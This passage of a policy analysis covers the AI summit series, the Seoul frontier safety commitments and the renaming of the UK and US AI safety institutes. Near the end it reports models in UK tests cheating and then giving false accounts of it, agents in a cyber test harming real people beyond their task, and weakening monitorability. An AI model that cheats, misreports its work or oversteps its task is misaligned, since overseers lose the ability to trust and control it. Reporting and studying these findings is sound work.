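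A *formal secretariat* would be independent of every summit host, with its own budget, staff and decision-making process. It could be part of an existing international organisation or be set up under its own agreement. It would offer the most continuity and a neutral office to track commitments, but it would also be the most expensive option, and governments would have to negotiate it first. Whoever housed it might gain influence over it. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, would be an obvious home, but China is not a member and might not trust a secretariat there.

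Velasco and colleagues chose the core team. *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, a civil society post on the OECD's AI site, reached a similar conclusion in the same month. It suggested permanent staff or a coordination arm, and a central platform for recording decisions, because the summits have no institution to keep a record of them.

Organisations usually come before their summits, so building any of this now would mean taking what Velasco and colleagues call a "reverse" path. It is cheap and flexible at the start, but they expect that it may require more complex negotiations later. They do not explain why; a likely reason is that governments will have formed habits by then. Governments that found an organisation by treaty settle who belongs, who pays and how members decide before the first regular meeting. Governments that set up a summit secretariat in 2027 would have to settle the same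 questions after hosts had grown used to choosing the guests and dozens of countries had grown used to being invited, so any answer would take something away from some of them.

The memo's main concern is political will, which it considers more important than any design. A head of government who can shape a summit around national priorities has a reason to attend and to assign officials to it. The negotiators can then use the event's visibility to get commitments from other governments and companies. If a committee set the agenda under fixed rules, the host might treat the summit as a chore, and some countries might stay away. This is plausible, but the memo offers little evidence for it and acknowledges another explanation, that the leaders of the first host countries were unusually determined.

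### What the hosts took up

Velasco and some of the same co-authors followed up on *The Future of the AI Summit Series* in July 2026. By then the series already matched some of the first memo's recommendations. The memo had proposed that governments choose hosts two years ahead, and they had named hosts through 2028. The Emirates got about two years' notice, while Switzerland got sixteen months from the announcement in New Delhi. The memo had also proposed rotating the summits between regions. They have alternated between Europe and Asia from the beginning, though no rule requires it. The gap between summits has grown from six months between Bletchley and Seoul to a year or more, which is roughly the memo's preferred annual schedule.

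Proposals that would have taken power from the host were not adopted. The largest was to split each summit into two tracks. In the first, a core group of leading AI countries would negotiate on advanced AI, with the big AI companies as observers. In the second, the host would invite a wider group to discuss AI in the public interest. The core group would also choose future hosts from competing bids, and its steering committee would maintain a multi-year plan. The July 2026 follow-up finds that the series still relies on informal governance, "host-driven agendas, and an ad hoc secretariat", and that this limits its long-term effect on policy. It again recommends the two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings to complement the summits.

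The 2027 summit in Geneva suggests one reason hosts have been slow to agree. The memo would let only core members bid, and Switzerland is not among the sixteen likely members it lists, which include India and the United Arab Emirates. Switzerland therefore could not have hosted the summit under these rules, even though the memo also recommends neutral venues so that all the major AI powers will come. Adding Switzerland to the core group would fix this case, but every other country outside the group that hopes to host one day would have the same reason to prefer the present system, in which it only has to volunteer.

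### The promise that companies made in Seoul

The harm from having no staff is easiest to see in what happened to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed them in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure and control severe risks from its most capable models. The text quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is fairly demanding. A company had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. The deadline was the next summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

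METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracked which companies had published a framework. When the deadline came in early 2025, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve of the twenty signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. These twelve had kept their promise, at least on paper. Six others had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

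Neither the French nor the Indian hosts appear to have published a count of their own. The UK government updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) once after publication, adding new signatories three days before the Paris summit opened. The safety panels that the Paris organisers cut had been on the official programme until the last minute, according to the consultancy DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit Nationalism Beats Out Multilateralism* (2025). France also had an awkward interest in the result, since Mistral is French. The United Arab Emirates will be in the same position in 2028 if Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has still not published by then.

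The number of companies with published frameworks stopped rising after Paris. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) counted twelve in May 2025. In November, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also counted "at least 12" and noted that more than half of these companies had announced their frameworks that year. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, published the same month, found that eight of the twenty signatories had no framework, including all three Chinese companies. Together, these counts imply that more than half of the frameworks came out between January and May 2025, probably because of the Paris deadline. The summits could therefore get companies to act by setting a date, even without any staff, but nobody was responsible for following up with the other eight once the date had passed.

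In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the quality of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%. They acknowledge that the standard is severe for such a young industry. The grades also measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the severity of the standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

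Every company in the study scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which was the core of what it had promised in the Seoul text. Often this was because the company used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions, and without a log of changes, an outsider could not easily tell whether a change was a sensible correction or a retreat. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the language is often too vague to determine whether a company has kept its word.

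A secretariat could have kept the official list, written to the eight missing companies and saved each version of every framework. It could also have asked in 2024, soon after the promise, what would count as a threshold. It could not have made anyone publish, and METR's count was probably as accurate as an official one would have been. But a company can ignore a non-profit's web page more comfortably than a report that ministers receive at a summit, provided that the host allows the report onto the agenda. France's treatment of the safety panels suggests that hosts cannot be relied on to do so, and a core team that answered to the host could not have guaranteed it.

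The EU and California have since turned a voluntary summit promise into a legal duty, which supports the growth view in one respect. Companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must send a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million when they violate it, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The EU and California, not the summits, enforce these duties.

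In 2026 another non-profit, Partnership on AI, promised in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track past and future summit commitments and to hold regular calls that would supply the Swiss hosts with recommendations. This work is useful, and a secretariat would do much of it, but Partnership on AI volunteered and can stop whenever it chooses.

### A report with its own staff

The International AI Safety Report also came out of the Bletchley summit, but unlike the summits, it has kept a team of writers and a secretariat from one edition to the next. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the report, and AISI and Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded, staff its secretariat. At the time of the 2025 memo, some 75 experts oversaw the report, with the support of 30 countries, the United Nations and the EU.

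An interim version of the International AI Safety Report appeared in May 2024, and the first full report in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed in autumn 2025 to cover developments between the annual editions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) came out the following February, with more than 1,100 references.

Summit hosts have not always given the report a prominent place. In Paris, the organisers moved a panel on its findings to a side event, according to DGA Group. A promise that depended on the host's attention might have ended there, but the report's staff did not work for the French government, so they went on to the next edition. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records that Bengio discussed it a year later in New Delhi with Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and Adam Beaumont, the director of AISI.

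The comparison is not quite fair to the Seoul commitments. Those commitments called for companies to limit their own products, whereas the scientific report requires nothing of them, so it would have been easier to sustain even with fewer staff. The report's secretariat is also national rather than international. It depends on the British government's continued interest and on one institute in Quebec, and the countries that nominate experts do not jointly control its budget. Still, the secretariat is the closest thing to a permanent staff that the summits have produced, and it shows that an activity can outlast an unsympathetic host if someone else employs the people who do it.

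### Did flexibility make the series work?

Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that the series succeeded because it had little structure. Britain could invite China to Bletchley without waiting for a treaty, and South Korea could seek promises from companies without a committee's permission. Velasco and colleagues, who want more structure, agree that the flexible model worked well for the first two summits and helped bring governments in.

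But Paris and New Delhi were just as flexible as Bletchley and Seoul. If flexibility explained the early results, the follow-up in Paris should have gone equally well. The first two summits also had the British team in common. Britain hosted one and co-hosted the other in the same format, and de Zoete was a lead negotiator for Seoul as well. For those six months, the series had something like the core team that the memo recommends. The team's role ended with Seoul, and the deadline it had helped set came due in Paris, where the host had other plans.

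Four summits are too few to prove this. France also wanted a different kind of summit, and a small permanent staff with good records would not have changed its mind. The record does suggest that governments keep volunteering to host because they are free to shape the event, and that follow-up depended on people who stayed involved.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to keeping such people. If a core team had ten members who cost CHF 200,000 each per year, the total would be CHF 2 million, a third of what Switzerland expects to spend on the main event in Geneva. It would be harder to persuade a host to let the team report on broken promises at the host's own summit, including those made by the host's companies.

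## How the summits' agenda changed after Paris

Each host sets the agenda, so a change of host can change what the summits are about. The closing texts are the best record of these changes. A central agency would need governments to agree that advanced AI is dangerous enough to regulate. Between 2023 and 2026, the texts moved away from that subject, while the number of countries supporting them tripled.

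### Four declarations compared

The UK government published the Bletchley text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In Seoul, leaders issued a declaration, and ministers issued a longer statement the next day. The Australian government reprinted both in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) posted the Paris statement with its signatories, and the Embassy of India in Belgrade did the same for the New Delhi text, as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

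| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Misuse and loss of control, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology; also disinformation, bias and privacy | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | Risks to information integrity | None |
| Advanced AI singled out | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Main promises | Shared scientific understanding; national policies based on risk | Thresholds for severe risk; cooperation between institutes | A platform for public interest AI; observatories on energy and jobs | Governments "take note" of voluntary frameworks and platforms |
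| Further body or meeting | A research network on frontier AI safety; a meeting in 2024 | A network of institutes; the summit in France | The UN's dialogue and scientific panel; no further summit in the series | A voluntary network of AI for science institutions; no further summit |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
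| United States and China | Both | United States only | China only | Both |

At Bletchley, governments accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or by failing to do what people intended. The governments also mentioned everyday problems such as bias, but the agenda they set concerned the most capable models.

The ministers in Seoul were more exact. They wrote that a model could pose a severe risk if it gave meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. An agency would have to turn descriptions like these into thresholds, which the ministers hoped to propose before the Paris summit.

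The Paris statement contains no thresholds and no account of what happened to the proposals. The governments that signed it praised the first two summits, noted the companies' voluntary commitments and promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity. The New Delhi statement, a year later, did not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier".

The agenda had begun to widen before Paris. At the Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted, leaders declared safety, innovation and inclusivity to be interrelated goals. They added the new subjects to safety, whereas the French and Indian texts largely replaced it.

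None of the four texts is binding, so their promises differ mainly in how specific and how firm they are. At Bletchley, governments resolved to support research on frontier AI safety. In Paris, they listed projects, including an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. In New Delhi, they mostly took note of things that others might use, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in a short text.

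The texts also stopped naming the next summit. At Bletchley, governments looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and in Seoul they looked forward to France. The Paris statement points instead to events outside the series, such as a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum on ethics, and commits its signatories to starting the UN's AI governance dialogue and scientific panel. It does not name India as the next host, although India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-hosted the meeting. The New Delhi text does not mention Geneva, the next host, either. To found an agency, a summit's members will have to mandate a permanent body, and they have not used a joint text to mandate another meeting since Seoul.

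At Bletchley, a large group of countries including China agreed on what the dangers were, but only a much smaller group, without China, agreed to act on them through testing. *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement that the UK government issued as chair on the second day, names ten countries and the EU, together with companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, describe the outcome as an agreement that states would test new models before release. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul.

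### Two refusals in Paris

France had signalled a wider agenda by September 2024, as Belfield noted at the time, well before the American government changed. The programme had five parts: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation, trust in AI, and global governance. Lucia Velasco pointed out in a paper for GovAI that safety was one topic under trust in AI.

The summit was also meant to promote France. President Emmanuel Macron announced more than €109 billion of planned investment in French AI, according to CSIS. Companies used the main stage to show new products, while researchers and campaigners discussed loss of control over AI at some of the roughly 100 side events. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

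American Vice President J.D. Vance told leaders at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025 that his speech was about AI opportunity, whereas safety had been the title of an earlier conference. In the transcript published as *Remarks* (2025), he makes four points: American AI would remain the world's gold standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs for American workers. The Spectator, a British magazine, introduced its transcript, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, with the remark that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

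Vance was open to some kinds of international rules. His speech called for "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI technology instead of strangling it, and his sharpest complaints were about European laws on online content and data protection. The administration's position had hardened by the following year, when the White House science director said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that it totally rejected global governance of AI.

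The United States refused to sign the Paris statement and declined to explain why, the Law Gazette reported. CSIS wrote that the Americans reportedly objected to the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A source close to the organisers, quoted by the business news site PYMNTS, had expected the refusal because of American resistance to strict regulation. CSIS's account fits the text better, because the statement supports new UN bodies and mentions gender equality and sustainability but contains no regulations.

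Britain also refused to sign, but explained why. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found too little in it on the harder questions that AI raises for national security, and too little practical clarity on global governance. Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. The prime minister's office denied following Washington, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. In the same report, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, found it difficult to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with.

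The two sets of objections seemed to call for opposite changes. The drafters would have had to add something on security and on how global governance should work to satisfy Britain, and remove much of what they had written about international cooperation to satisfy the United States. In response, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on the UN and other existing forums.

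### New Delhi's wider audience and lighter text

India held the next summit, which was far larger than Bletchley or any other before it. Singh and colleagues count about 600,000 visitors, more than 300 exhibitors and 22 heads of state or government. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), an assessment by two participants from the American think tank and their colleagues, counts 300,000 visitors. S. Krishnan, the senior official in India's IT ministry, described the open admission as a deliberate effort to democratise the summit. Attendees told NBC News, in *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026), that it was accessible to far more people than earlier summits but had fewer of the top officials and executives who make policy.

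The organisers arranged the work under three headings, people, planet and progress, and seven themes:

- skills and human capital
- access for social empowerment
- trustworthy AI
- energy efficiency and resilience
- science
- wider access to AI resources, such as computing power
- economic growth and social good

Most of these concern who gets to use AI and what they gain from it. India chose that focus as host, and the choice was defensible given its interests. Singh and colleagues argue that earlier summits had neglected how AI could reach people whom existing technology serves badly. They also worry that rules written around the needs of the leading developers could entrench those developers.

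The theme of trustworthy AI came closest to the original subject. Its working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the corresponding part of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". In that part, governments recognised the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures and "appropriate policy frameworks". They also recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. It could help a government test a hospital's chatbot, but it does not include criteria for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

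Press reports give different totals for the signatories, mostly because they were published on different dates and only some count organisations. The Indian state broadcaster reported 88 countries and organisations in *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Three days later, the news agency IANS added Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The embassy's list has 89 entries, 87 of them countries, and includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. Singh and colleagues give a still later total of 92 countries, plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

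Every count of the New Delhi signatories includes the United States, China, Russia and the UK. Comparing the New Delhi text with the Paris statement helps explain why the United States signed. The New Delhi text drops the references to the UN's dialogue and scientific panel, human rights and gender equality, and replaces them with a promise to respect national sovereignty. India had removed much of what the Americans reportedly disliked and had asked for nothing that would limit what they did at home.

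Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its stated reasons for refusing to sign in Paris. The New Delhi text has even less on global governance and does not mention national security, so those objections applied at least as strongly in 2026. Perhaps the government minded these gaps less because the text committed it to so little, or found it easier to sign alongside the United States.

India also obtained promises from thirteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian company Sarvam AI. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, they agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, and to strengthen testing in languages and cultures that AI serves poorly. The findings are meant to help governments make policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for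 growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

The two New Delhi commitments are sensible, and the work on languages overlaps with the Network's joint tests, some of which examined how models behave in different languages. But in Seoul, companies had promised to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold, and neither New Delhi commitment would require that. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI made both sets of promises, so the change reflects what the hosts asked for as well as which companies took part.

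### What Switzerland has announced

The theme of the Geneva summit in June 2027 is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The two priorities BAKOM lists are to seize the opportunities of AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all" and to foster its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The Swiss government also describes the event as a summit on AI governance, a subject the Indian government did not emphasise.

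The return of the word "safe" is a small change of direction. But it refers to the *use* of AI, whereas the governments at Bletchley were worried about what developers might build. A bank that checks its credit-scoring system for errors is using AI safely, whether or not the company that made the underlying model has tested if it could help someone make biological weapons. Neither the theme nor the priorities single out advanced AI.

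Switzerland has left itself room to do so. BAKOM says the framework should stay open to new developments, and the government plans a series of public consultations and preparatory events called Road to Geneva. It announced the priorities in August 2026, a month before leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models. Those governments still have time to ask for the subject to be put on the agenda in Geneva.

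### A lost subject or a wider membership

One reading of this history is that the summits gave up the subject an agency would deal with. Velasco made the main argument for this reading in the paper for GovAI, before the Paris summit. Leaders already discuss AI in general through the G7, the G20, the OECD, UNESCO, the World Economic Forum and the UN's AI for Good summit. The summit series was the only major forum that focused primarily on advanced AI, and most of its early successes concerned advanced AI. Velasco therefore wanted the series to keep that focus, keep involving companies and civil society, and align its agenda with the safety institutes' work. The summits could then help the institutes agree on research priorities, share data and perhaps coordinate their response to a new danger.

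Velasco expected that with a broad agenda, senior people would stop making time for the summits, those who came would spread their attention too thinly, and each host would find it harder to build on the last one's work.

The forecast about senior attendees has not come true so far. Several dozen heads of state went to Paris and about twenty went to New Delhi, though visitors there noticed a shortage of other policymakers. Large events about growth and investment evidently appeal to heads of government.

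The forecast about continuity has held up much better. The governments in New Delhi did not mention the public interest platform or the observatories from Paris, and launched or noted new platforms of their own. The Paris text had at least acknowledged the commitments from Seoul. As the range of possible subjects grows, each host has more freedom to start new projects and less reason to finish those it inherits. An agency would need governments to keep their commitments from year to year, since a limit on a dangerous capability is of little use if they drop it a year later.

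The more hopeful reading, which has some merit, is that the series gained the broad membership an agency would need and that safety work survived elsewhere. Of the 87 countries on the New Delhi list, 61 had not been at Bletchley. Governments without frontier developers at home have little reason to join a body that only restricts the technology. An agency without them would leave gaps, because a developer could move its data centres to a country outside the rules.

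But the United States and China, the states that matter most for advanced AI, had both accepted the warning about catastrophic harm in 2023, so the summits did not need to drop the subject to win them over. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia had accepted it too. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye are also on the New Delhi list. India added dozens of other countries and brought the Americans back after Paris. No host has asked a group that large to sign a text about dangerous capabilities, so it is difficult to know how many of the added countries would have done so.

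The 87 countries endorsed a text but did not join an organisation, and they have no duty to pay, report or attend again. Six of the countries at Bletchley did not sign in Paris, and five of these signed in New Delhi, so governments treat each text as a separate decision. The list of signatories would help an organiser decide whom to invite to a founding conference, but it gives very little indication of which countries would accept inspections, or even a common testing procedure.

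Brookings makes the best case that safety stayed on the agenda. Its participants conclude that safety persists as a practical problem for testing and standards. They point to the *International AI Safety Report*, a new American initiative to develop standards for AI agents, and a framework under which companies report on their practices to the OECD, which is now preparing a second version. Discussions at the summit also covered the difficulty that models improve so quickly that existing tests no longer measure their limits. Testing how reliably models do known tasks seemed a more manageable place to start.

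This work is useful, but little of it depends on what governments wrote in New Delhi. The report has its own staff, the OECD runs the reporting framework and the American government runs the initiative on agents. Brookings also cites the network of institutes as evidence and describes the American institute as still convening it, although the UK had become its coordinator three months earlier. If safety work continues in these places, an agency could one day draw on it even if the summits contribute nothing, so it is weak evidence that the summits could seed one.

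Brookings also sees an opening in the American signature, which may show that Washington will accept voluntary cooperation while it opposes new governing bodies. The text supports the claim about voluntary cooperation, but the American delegation said it would not accept an agency with a mandate to set or check rules.

There is therefore better evidence that the summits moved away from safety than that they gained a membership a central agency could use. The change in agenda is also easier to reverse than a treaty, since the next host can write a different one. Switzerland could propose a paragraph on dangerous capabilities for the closing text in Geneva and see which governments are still willing to sign. Bletchley is the only summit so far where the United States and China both signed such a paragraph.

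## What the renaming of the British and American institutes changed

Dangerous capabilities have largely disappeared from the summits' closing texts, so work on them is most likely to have continued at the AI safety institutes, which have permanent staff and test models throughout the year. But the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Critics such as Rachovitsa were partly right to conclude that the American institute now attends only to security, but largely wrong to conclude the same about the British one.

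| | AISI before February 2025 | AISI since | US institute before June 2025 | CAISI since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated mission | Safety of advanced AI | Serious risks with security implications | Safety of advanced AI | Voluntary standards, national security testing, comparison with foreign AI |
| Budget and staff | £100 million until 2030 | A further £120 million, announced in October 2026 | $10 million and about a dozen staff | No figures in the June 2025 announcement |
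| Legal basis | Part of a government department, without regulatory powers | The same | Part of NIST, without regulatory powers | Part of NIST; a House draft bill of June 2026 would establish it by law |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | The same two agreements, renegotiated, and new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Tests and publications | Joint tests with the US institute | Reports on oversight, cheating, persuasion and cyberattacks | Joint tests with AISI | More than 40 evaluations completed by May 2026, some on unreleased models |

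### What Britain dropped and what it kept

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes the new focus as serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence.

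The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. So checking whether a model ranks job applicants differently by ethnic background, for example, is no longer a priority for AISI. The institute kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks and added work on crime.

Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. But the institute's work cannot be entirely unchanged if its focus is new. Ten days later, Kyle gave the Commons science committee a similar explanation in a letter from his department (DSIT, 2025), adding that Britain could not seize the opportunities of AI without mitigating the risks.

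AI Now (2025), an American research institute, criticised the change for a different reason. It took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to using frontier AI in defence and national security, where the models' cyber vulnerabilities could be a threat. The worry is reasonable, because an institute that works closely with the armed forces may find it awkward to report that a model they want is unfit for use.

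Neither Kyle nor Hogarth mentioned loss of control over AI. This omission attracted less attention than others, but it is the most important one for anyone who hopes to build an agency on AISI's work. Security in Rachovitsa's sense, protection against outside threats, does not cover a model that deceives its own developer without being told to. If AISI had stopped studying such behaviour, the critics would have been right about the subject that worried governments most at Bletchley.

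### AISI's work on loss of control since 2025

AISI continued to test models for safety problems after it was renamed. In July 2026 it published the results of cyber tests that checked whether five leading models would break the rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five did and that, when questioned, most gave a false account of what they had done. No attacker was involved. This behaviour is a small-scale version of the problem that governments at Bletchley called a failure to do what people intended.

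Two further reports deal with oversight. Companies increasingly use models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and it is now common for a second model, called a monitor, to watch the first. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it does harm. In May 2026, AISI set out how AI systems might become harder to monitor and investigate. It then tracked the problem while testing frontier models before their release. On 2 December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected.

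The AI Security Institute (2026) also raised these concerns about the growing risks in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham dated 29 November 2026. Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026), a member who was present, published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute was highly uncertain but believed that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

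AISI therefore did not give up safety work. Some of its research does not fit the narrower mission well. For example, its large study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people is at least as relevant to democratic debate as to crime.

A weaker version of the criticism still holds. AISI has continued to study loss of control because its staff and successive ministers wanted it to, but its stated 2025 mission does not require it to continue. Kyle changed the mission with a speech, and research on deception has no more protection from such a change now than research on bias had then.

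In August 2026 AISI also disclosed a failure of its own. AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. The institute had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, and the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that followed: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of test design. By 1 October it could resume most of the work.

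The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, helped with these repairs. This was an advantage of being close to the security services. A central agency that ran such tests itself would face the same danger and would have to borrow that kind of help from a member state or pay for its own.

### More money for AISI, but no legal powers

The security label has not hurt AISI's budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes an additional £120 million for the institute to test new systems and develop technical standards. That is more than the £100 million until 2030 that Araujo and colleagues reported in 2024. A research institute for AI ethics would have been harder to fund under the heading "AI Security", where the Treasury listed the money beside £165 million for defences against biological threats and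 £60 million for a national cyber shield.

The British institute's legal position has hardly changed. It is a directorate of a government department and still relies on developers' goodwill, and its access to models before release has been under threat, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). They nonetheless rate the institute as highly effective. Its tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and it has attracted strong technical staff despite paying less than private companies.

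British politicians disagree about whether goodwill is enough. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report from November, lists ten gaps in the country's approach, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of a power to stop a dangerous one. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder. But AISI's good relations with companies may depend partly on its having no powers over them.

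The government has so far sided with the companies on this point. In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Reynolds argued that because the United States and China dominate frontier development, Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it passed such a law alone. That argument has much less force against rules that many countries adopt together. A week earlier, Burnham had called for international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks.

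### CAISI's new tasks

The American change went further than the British one. On 3 June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said these standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology and became the industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI.

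Some of CAISI's tasks continued the earlier work. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also help write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems.

The other tasks concern competition between countries. CAISI would compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign AI, and look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' models. It would help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. It would also represent the United States abroad in opposing foreign regulation of American technology that the department considers burdensome and unnecessary.

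Observers disagreed about what this list meant. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece that Harvard's Kennedy School republished in part, saw priorities shifting from long-term risks and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the fact that the institute would continue its core mission under a new name. MacKenzie is right that much of the testing continues, since it still covers the weapons and cyberattacks that the old institute worried about, but Carvao is right that the purpose has changed. The new name would matter little if the list included only the tests, but it also instructs the institute to resist foreign regulation, which makes it an awkward partner for governments that want to write international rules.

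Work on loss of control is also less secure at CAISI than at AISI. It is hard to present a model evading its developers as a demonstrable risk before it has happened. Lutnick listed covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems, although the British tests for cheating suggest that models from any country could show it. Nobody has made loss of control a priority at CAISI, but CAISI may well study it anyway, since evaluators testing cyber skills will notice a model that cheats.

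### The agreements of May 2026

CAISI kept its access to models after its purpose changed. The US institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

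Under the agreements, CAISI tests models before and after release and conducts related research. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. This matters because a public model may refuse a question about nerve agents whether or not it could answer correctly. Testing without safeguards lets evaluators find out what information a criminal could get from the model by defeating them.

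Experts from elsewhere in government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes to bring together specialists in AI and national security from different agencies. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Eleven months earlier, Lutnick had put CAISI in charge of unclassified tests only, so its work was already moving closer to that of the security agencies.

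### Executive Order 14409

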